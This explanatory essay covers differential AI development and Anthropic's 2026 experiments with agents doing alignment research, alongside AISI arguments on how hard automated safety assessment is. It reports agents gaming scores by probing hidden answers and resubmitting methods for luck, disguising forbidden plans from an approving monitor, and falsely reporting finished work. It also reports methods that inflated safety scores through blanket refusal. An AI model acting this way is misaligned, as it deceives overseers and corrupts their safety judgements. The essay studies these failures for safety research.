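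Biology shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a tool has good uses. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, draws on a RAND study of the balance between biological attack and defense, in which attackers have most of the advantages. A pathogen spreads by itself and costs far less to make than billions of vaccine doses. An attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. Attackers can keep trying until someone stops them, but a single failure to stop a pandemic could be disastrous. Defenders have more money and better laboratories, though, and can mostly work in the open.

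Moulange considers AI protein design neutral, because it helps about as much with making a disease worse as with treating it. By Bostrom's rule, such a tool would leave security unchanged, and Moulange argues that it isn't enough to improve defenses in a field that already favors attackers. In the worked example, even speeding up all thinking equally gives a larger gain to the side with less physical work to do. The protein designs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 may lead to valuable medicines, but that alone doesn't make them protective.

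Microbial forensics is a clearer case. It involves working out whether someone engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from, and it can deter attackers without giving them anything useful. Moulange recommends questions from Jason Matheny of RAND for sorting technologies before anyone builds them. They include how long a rival power would take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it, and how long a terrorist group with the resources of Al Qaeda would take.

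A protective tool achieves nothing until defenders use it. Moulange complains that researchers often release AI tools for vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need them or can easily run them. A product can also stall for commercial reasons. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then essentially shelved it and used the same technology for a shingles vaccine.

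Moulange proposes giving defenders earlier access to the best models and running randomized trials to measure how much the models help them. Anthropic applied the same logic when it released Mythos Preview early to cybersecurity partners.

### Safety research that also raises capabilities

Safety research can also make models more capable, as training on human ratings did, and so bring dangerous abilities sooner. In the worked example, if the thinking needed to develop the remedy goes five times as fast, the remedy arrives 1.2 years before the danger. But if the same research makes the thinking needed to develop the danger more than about 1.3 times as fast, the danger arrives first. The wait for the remedy is still shorter than it would be with no speed-up, as long as that factor stays below about 2.8.

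*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, measured how closely language models' scores on safety benchmarks follow their overall capability, a single score combining results from many ordinary tests of ability. Many safety scores followed it closely, including those on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safety advance. On some other benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, more capable models scored as less safe.

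The models in that study are long out of date, and a correlation between models doesn't show that safety research made any of them more capable. But the method still helps researchers choose projects. If a safety score rises whenever models improve, ordinary AI progress will raise it anyway, and safety researchers can do little to change the order in which safety and capabilities advance. They have more to gain from working on properties that stay the same or get worse as models improve.

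How much a project speeds up general AI progress depends on what it produces. Forethought expects a tool for automated negotiation to have little effect. The tool might attract more investment to AI, but it would also take talented people away from other AI work. Automated research is different because methods that automate one field may help automate another. An agent that can write code and run experiments for alignment research can do much of the same work for capabilities research.

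Forethought judges whether a project like this is worth pursuing by comparing the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of having more time to prepare if nobody builds it. Suppose a project brings alignment methods forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by two. Researchers then have four more months to use those methods before dangerous AI arrives, but everyone else who is preparing, from lawmakers to vaccine manufacturers, has two fewer. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on how much those groups would have achieved in the extra two months.

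Developers can also try to make the underlying technology safer, for example by building agents out of language models that work in readable steps, instead of training a whole system end to end. Forethought sees promise in this but warns that advancing a new approach to AI may speed up general progress more than building a single application would.

### Where the uses of AI fall

General AI R&D automation speeds up nearly everything that better AI can do. In biology, this could widen the gap between a danger and its remedy. The effect would be even worse if, as Lermen argues, capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research. In the worked example, the gap would grow from two years to four if the thinking needed to create the danger became five times as fast and the thinking needed to develop the remedy became only twice as fast.

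The 2002 paper that introduced differential technological development also makes a serious argument on the other side. Bostrom thought that superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could help people handle many other dangers, and humanity would have to face the dangers of AI at some point anyway. He worried about self-replicating machines built atom by atom, and expected superintelligence to shorten the time between their arrival and an adequate defense. He thought that building such machines first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

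The argument depends on how much the danger from AI would fall if people had longer to prepare. Suppose that other threats carry a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and that advanced AI would end them. Waiting ten years for AI then adds about 2 percentage points of risk. If AI itself carries a 20 percent risk, the delay is worthwhile as long as ten more years of preparation would remove at least a tenth of that risk. These figures are invented, and the assumption that AI would end all other threats is generous. Sandberg points out that superintelligence might be unable to handle some risks and might create new ones.

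Alignment methods are among the remedies that should arrive before powerful AI. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if they don't. So the principle can support both speeding up AI to protect against other technologies and delaying it until people know how to make it safe. Anyone who thinks AI is the larger danger has reason to put alignment first.

AI for external goods isn't necessarily protective either. A new cancer drug can save many lives without making a pandemic or a dangerous AI system less likely to do harm. Saving those lives is a good reason to develop the drug, but differential acceleration doesn't provide another. Some external goods might reduce danger indirectly. Forethought mentions AI that improves harvests, which could make wars over food less likely, but expects tools aimed directly at a danger to reduce it more.

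AI for vaccines can selectively speed up protection if it targets likely pandemic threats and someone pays for the trials and factories. In software, an agent that finds security flaws helps whoever gets its results first, while an agent that rewrites old programs to remove whole classes of flaws mainly helps defenders. Both kinds of work can reduce danger without a new generation of AI, though better general models would help with both.

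Automated alignment research is the only use of AI to build AI that could count as selective acceleration. It qualifies only if agents advance alignment more than their methods and results advance capabilities, which depends partly on how good the agents are at alignment research and when companies start using them for it. Forethought recommends preparing the data and tests for alignment research in advance, and persuading the people who allocate compute to make alignment one of the first fields in which research is automated on a large scale.

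## What happened when AI agents did alignment research

The case for using agents in alignment research starts with how fast the rest of AI research is moving. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, safety researchers who work at their old speed get half as much done per generation of models. If capabilities research became ten times as fast, they would get a tenth as much done. Hiring could make up only some of this loss. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field already has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. A company can add agents much faster than it can train researchers.

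The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, proposed building an automated alignment researcher. Leike, now at Anthropic, sets out the current version in *Alignment is not solved*. He accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, whose work people could no longer understand, but he doesn't think people have to solve that problem themselves. He thinks they need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, since such a model could work out how to align a superintelligence if people eventually could. He expects building this model to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, because human experts could still read and check the work of a researcher at their own level.

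By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work and reading most of the transcripts, but the gain in output was still modest. In an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would give up, the tools raised output by 11 to 33 percent (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 and 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). In 2026, Anthropic ran two experiments that gave agents much more of the work, from coming up with ideas to testing them.

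### A weak teacher and a stronger student

The first experiment, published in April, is about how a supervisor can train something more capable than itself. Wen and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and a model eight times its size as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. During training the student saw only the teacher's judgements, some of them wrong, and never the correct ones. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too. The measure of success is

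performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the score the same student gets when it trains on the correct judgements. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best score is 80 percent, a student that reaches 65 percent has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to do better. They worked separately but shared findings and code, and they could use the code for the four earlier methods. A remote server scored each attempt. The agents recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

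The agents had far more time than the two human researchers, who would have put in 112 hours if they worked eight hours a day for seven days. The researchers were also adjusting old methods, not inventing new ones. But Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its later experiment, and at that rate the $18,000 spent on the agents would buy only 120 hours of human work. The agents therefore achieved much more for roughly the same money.

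One of their methods, which recovered 0.78, first has the untrained student judge each pair of answers, in several wordings and both orders. It uses the results to estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, corrects the teacher's judgements, and trains the student on the corrected judgements. It then repeats the process with the improved student.

People still helped by sending the agents in different directions. One agent started with interpretability tools and another with reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times as much as the humans had. More detailed instructions made things worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents stopped running quick tests of an idea before committing to it.

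The methods worked less well outside the task for which the agents had developed them. The best one recovered 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, still twice the human result. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems and gained half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the larger model for its opinions in too simple a way. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had recovered 0.78. If so, the best method has not been tested at that scale.

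The agents also cheated in ways that no researcher had predicted. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others extracted hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found. But even agents that didn't cheat could submit unlimited attempts, so part of the 0.97 may come from tuning to that test. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence of how good the methods are.

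### Ten kinds of bad behavior

The second experiment, from August, made cheating harder and was closer to the everyday work of an alignment team. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents retrain small open models to remove ten kinds of bad behavior. They chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, agents' mistakes are harder to catch on tasks without a clear measure of success. The table shows how far the agents' best method moved each model from its original score toward a perfect one.

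| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it otherwise gives as true | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
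| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

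For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, wrote a description of it and coded it. Once an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The monitor rejected any method that trained the target model to imitate Claude or another stronger model, because the improvement had to come from the method itself.

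The agents knew which three to five benchmarks counted toward their score, but they never saw the test questions. They also knew from their instructions that a further benchmark would test whether the methods worked more generally, but not which one. Chen and colleagues stored that benchmark where the agents had no permission to read it.

### How the scoring works

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap that the method closes:

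share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is

overall score = (share 1 × share 2 × … × share n)^(1/n)

The geometric mean lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gaps on three benchmarks has a geometric mean of 40 percent, so it ranks below a method that closes 50 percent of each. With an ordinary average it would rank higher, at 57 percent. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its original score, its overall score is zero.

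Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks was necessary. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes three teams of eight agents that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse nearly everything.

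A method also had to pass a check on general ability, covering many academic subjects, school mathematics and following instructions. This check was lenient, rejecting a method only if the model had clearly become worse, which at these sample sizes meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but this check can't show that. The later version of the paper says the methods "largely" preserve capability.

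### Whether the models really behaved better

On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A harder test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another, and a judge model scores the worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure in this test.

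The improvement varied a lot. For prompt injection, the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations, which is 86 percent of the way to a perfect score of 1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way, even though the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well as the winner. The later rounds may therefore have raised the benchmark score without making the model more honest, though Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to be sure.

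The agents also tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 percent. Another scored 48 percent, but it made the model less helpful by causing it to refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem and set up a check that rejected the method, which would otherwise have ranked as the safest.

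### The agents and 28 human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. All 28 had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and they had up to eight hours per idea. The team then carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On jailbreaks, they closed 67 percent of the gap, compared with 10 percent for the best human idea. On sycophancy, they closed 26 percent, compared with 12 percent. The result was closer on deception, where Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal.

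The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The human researchers handed in a written idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The scoring added to the humans' disadvantage, because an idea that failed to improve one benchmark got zero, even if a small change would have fixed it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The participants also may not have been as good as the best alignment researchers at AI companies, who have more time and resources.

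The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favors lucky ones. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Luck of that size couldn't explain the gap on jailbreaks, but it could explain much of the gap on sycophancy. Anthropic's chart for deception makes an even less fair comparison, showing 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for the humans. The agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, while the humans' figure averages six single ideas, good and bad.

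The experiment better supports dividing the work between people and agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training. People could choose the benchmarks, let agents try hundreds of methods, and then refine the most promising ones.

### Why human ideas didn't help

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. In 30 runs, the agents received one of the researchers' proposals and were told to implement it faithfully first, then improve on or abandon it. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Those teams began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

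The agents still had human ideas to draw on, because every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one published technique, which trains the model on those of its own answers that don't flatter the user. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were very similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own answers as examples. The researchers' proposals may have added little to what the agents had already read.

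In the April experiment, by contrast, different starting directions helped a lot. Those directions were vague hints meant to spread the agents out, and the agents had no literature survey of the kind the August teams used. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Mini-papers that agents can't rewrite

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning the code. Chen and colleagues therefore required a "mini-paper" for each one before training began. It explains why the failure occurs and why the method should fix it, cites at least five earlier works, and describes the training objective, data and settings. It contains no results. The system then freezes the text and later publishes it beside the score, so an agent can't look at a good result and invent a theory that would have predicted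 it. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason.

One mini-paper on sycophancy proposes having a model answer a question, adding a user objection, and training the model to prefer a reply that keeps the first answer over one that gives in. A person can understand this without reading code and can immediately ask what happens when the first answer was wrong.

A mini-paper is useful only if it matches the code. A second monitor compares the two and rejects the method if the code does something materially different or the text omits an important detail. If the agent changes the code after approval, it must go through the check again. But the monitor that approves the code is Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same problems they do. People would also need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read 1,601 mini-papers at 15 minutes each,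 and the methods got more complex as each run went on.

### Cheating under closer watch

After the runs, another monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by luck. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves methods. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

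The true rate could be higher, since the monitor could most easily catch agents that wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that pursued a high score harder could tamper with the scoring or hide its reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in this study, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

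### Training a stronger model

So far, a strong model had been improving much weaker ones. A company that relies on automated alignment research would eventually need today's model to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

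In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

This is the most relevant result for AI that builds AI, and it suggests that a fault doesn't have to grow from one generation to the next. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, which was also used for the final comparison. The audit covered ten problems, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more. The early model had already received some alignment-related training. The two-point difference in ability is also small, so it gives little idea of what would happen if the successor were far more capable than the model training it. The experiment also didn't test whether the good behavior would survive further training on other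 tasks.

### Who designs the tests

In both experiments, people decided what counted as success. For the August study, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the answers were right and that the test provoked the intended behavior. If agents could do this checking, people could hand over much more of the research.

AI agents were still poor at alignment research in the autumn of 2026. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to design benchmarks for AI research skills. A good benchmark has to be fair but hard enough to show what models can't yet do. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in the design, scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent made without human direction, so the test was nearly useless. Another benchmark tested whether models can judge if an author's reply resolves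 a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version made when a person specified the aim in one sentence, and 66 on the version made with a detailed specification and selected source material. On a second subject, recognizing research ideas that have already failed, it scored 91 with the one-sentence aim and 84 with the fuller guidance.

These figures come from a few runs with ten tasks each, and the detailed specification came with better source material, so the instructions alone may not explain the improvement. The agent working without direction also chose a different subject. Still, the finding is compatible with Anthropic's. Its agents already had benchmarks that defined success, so they could work out for themselves how to achieve it. Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring, and a detailed human plan made a large difference on one of the two subjects. Li and colleagues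 expect people to matter less for this work as models improve.

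## Whether automated alignment research can keep pace

In both of Anthropic's experiments, agents made fast progress on problems for which people had already defined success, but keeping pace with AI R&D automation would take more than that. Because alignment and capabilities research have no common unit of speed, Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) suggests judging pace by whether people solve alignment for a given level of ability in time for the first AI systems that reach it.

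Griffin's AISI colleagues Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

### A chain of safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents helps certify the next. People first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align Agent 1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely Agent 1 is to be safe. Safe here means not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2. People hand over more of the work each time, and the process is supposed to lead eventually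 to a superintelligence.

The estimate that an agent is safe has to be calibrated as well as high. About 99 percent of the agents that researchers give a 99 percent chance of being safe should actually be safe. If an agent will do alignment research itself, researchers also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge its work well enough to assess its successor.

If Agent 0 is scheming after all, it can sabotage the research. The researchers might also fail to find a way to align the next agent, but then they know they have failed and can stop. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the case in which the researchers wrongly believe they have succeeded.

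### Tasks that people judge badly

Proving a theorem is a crisp task, because it has clear criteria for success and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is also systematically wrong. Asking more people helps if their mistakes are random, but it only makes everyone more confident if they all tend to make the same mistake.

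Scientists have made such mistakes for decades at a time. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas. Researchers correct mistakes less reliably in fields where ideas are harder to test, such as psychology.

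Alignment research includes several tasks of this kind. Researchers can't safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behavior of weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal about the system. They also have to choose which research to pursue and combine the results into one estimate. Even an agent with a well-defined job, such as searching for bad behavior, has to decide what to look for, how to build a realistic scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous reply.

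Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers have made many parts of the field measurable. They can score methods for training a strong model with a weak one, and they can have one model try to provoke bad behavior in another. By that second measure, Claude models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Where no measure exists, Leike suggests writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimize for it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. Decisions that depend on research taste take up a small fraction of the team's time, so automating everything else would still help enormously.

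But a quick decision can still determine whether the whole plan works. For instance, the final judgement that a model is safe to deploy might take one meeting. Leike also concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite focusing one of its research programs on them for much of the year. Someone also still has to judge whether a measure tracks what people care about. In Anthropic's August experiment, for example, the best method against deception helped far more on the benchmarks than in the open-ended test.

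### Mistakes that reviewers miss

AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Testers can catch this easily because they know the tasks are impossible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes misreporting that is harder to catch, based on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models exaggerated most on work that was difficult to check, and their write-ups sometimes convinced other copies of the model that they had succeeded. The researcher saw about a 70 percent chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar problems to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree.

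Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch than people's. One is that training an agent to win reviewers' approval can remove the mistakes they notice and leave the ones they miss. For example, if an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 80, training might remove 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The agent would then make only 28 mistakes, but reviewers would miss 20 of them, or 71 percent. Because reviewers would find 8 mistakes instead of 80, the agent would seem ten times as reliable, although just as many mistakes would get past them as before. Training could also reward new mistakes that look convincing.

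Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and so miss more mistakes. In the long run, agents might justify an alignment method with arguments that no person can follow. Finally, agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

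People review each other's work badly too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

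AI reviewers may do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems may have reported many errors that weren't there. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions could be especially dangerous in a safety assessment, because its conclusion can be wrong if nobody ran a necessary test.

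Reviewers judge research much more accurately when they can see how it was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes audits that looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-made research. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Access to records of the work raised this to 81.5 percent. Automation makes such records easier to get, because a company can record everything an agent does far more easily than everything a person does.

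None of these studies shows how well alignment experts would review agents' alignment research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a blind test in which safety researchers would look for flaws in AI-written work, but its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form.

### Ten studies with the same flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Let each paper have a 10 percent chance of being misleading, meaning that it would find nothing wrong even if Agent N+1 were scheming. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten papers are misleading is

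0.1^10 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. But the papers might all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is false, and its failure would make every paper misleading, then all ten are misleading at least 5 percent of the time. That is 500 million times as often. Each paper can still have a 10 percent chance of being misleading, so nobody would discover the problem by examining the papers one at a time.

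To see the effect on the safety assessment, let s be the chance of scheming before anyone does the studies, and let m be the chance that all the studies are misleading. Assume that an agent that isn't scheming always passes. If every study finds nothing wrong, the chance of scheming becomes

(s × m) ÷ (s × m + 1 − s)

The table uses an invented starting chance of 20 percent.

| Evidence, all of it reassuring | Chance that all of it is misleading | Remaining chance of scheming |
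|---|---|---|
| One study | 10% | 2.4% |
| Ten independent studies | One in ten billion | About one in 40 billion |
| Ten studies that share the flaw | 5% | 1.2% |
| The same ten, plus one that doesn't share it | 0.5% | 0.12% |

Nine more studies with the same flaw only halve the risk that remains after the first. A single study that doesn't rely on the theory then cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. So agents that can write thousands of papers add little safety unless some of the papers use different assumptions and methods.

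People share assumptions too. Before 2008, analysts who priced mortgage investments used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how often loans would fail together. But people's errors seem more varied than AI systems' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Correlations among human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3.

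For the average of n forecasts with equally large errors, a standard formula converts the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a million would be worth only 1.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three are worth 2.1. The survey of agent swarms similarly reports that nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to about two independent votes. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer.

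Using several models still helps if someone can recognize the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Pooling worked better in Litvak's experiment because only one system has to point out an error, and a person can then check it against the paper. A safety assessment requires both finding flaws in individual studies and judging whether the model is safe. AI systems can help with the first, but a majority of them agreeing that a model is safe is weak evidence.

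One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will discount AI-made research because they know it is unreliable. A million AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as a thousand human ones would. The main harm would then be wasted work rather than false confidence. This seems right for research that people already distrust, but they would still have to discount it by the right amount. Someone who counts the ten flawed papers as only five independent ones would put the chance that all of them are misleading at 1 in 100,000, when the true chance is 5 percent.

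### Tests that are unsafe to run

Scientists usually discover such mistakes when a prediction fails. Charlie Griffin argues that capabilities researchers can rely on this much more than alignment researchers can. A company that wants an AI system to make money could train it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and then on the value of a whole company. Each stage gives more direct feedback but carries more risk. Even at the last stage, the company might survive a failure and learn from it.

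The most direct test of a method for aligning superintelligence would be to build a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Safer tests are all indirect. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that if an agent cheats on capabilities research, a training run may fail and the team can try again, but the team may not get another chance if the agent cheats on a safety assessment.

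Indirect tests could be good enough if each generation of AI differs only slightly from the last. Leike expects a human-level automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which would let people adapt their safeguards as they go. A commenter on Griffin's note adds that companies now release models more often, so each differs less from the one before. Griffin accepts that the size of these steps matters a lot. If Agent N+1 is only slightly more capable than Agent N, a method that worked on Agent N will probably still work, and any failure may be small enough to survive.

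However, a small gain in ability can make much of the evidence unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to influence its own training. Every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. Faster AI R&D would also give people less time to examine each small step, which would make small steps less reassuring.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

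Alignment research isn't equally hard to check in all its parts. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge the results:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from capabilities research | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | A score improves | Predicting text more accurately | Making a model flatter users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments or mathematics support it | Explaining an unexpected training result | Finding out when a model pretends to be aligned |
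| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Choosing an overall plan for building advanced AI | Working out how a future system might become dangerous |

Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can check its ideas, not on how original they are. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but he wouldn't call it conceptual research because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

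Much alignment work is normal science by this definition, and Carlsmith thinks people could learn to judge it about as well as they judge biology or physics. In some ways it is easier, because researchers can examine every part of a neural network, repeat experiments at computer speed, and often use less compute than capabilities experiments need. People have a much worse record with conceptual research. Philosophers still disagree about old questions, and nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence in time to use it.

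An overall safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, since it combines many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Carlsmith therefore largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about which work is hardest to hand over, but is more hopeful because agents could first do a huge amount of experimental alignment research, including research on how to check conceptual work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher this way without first making major conceptual advances that they couldn't test.

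### Which research speeds up first

Carlsmith's distinction is one of the sources for a forecast, posted on an online forum, of which AI research will first become ten times as fast. The forecast covers five areas of safety research, including interpretability and alignment theory, and five of capabilities research, including training efficiency and tools for agents. It rates each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that automation should help more. Averaging the ratings within each group gives the following:

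| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
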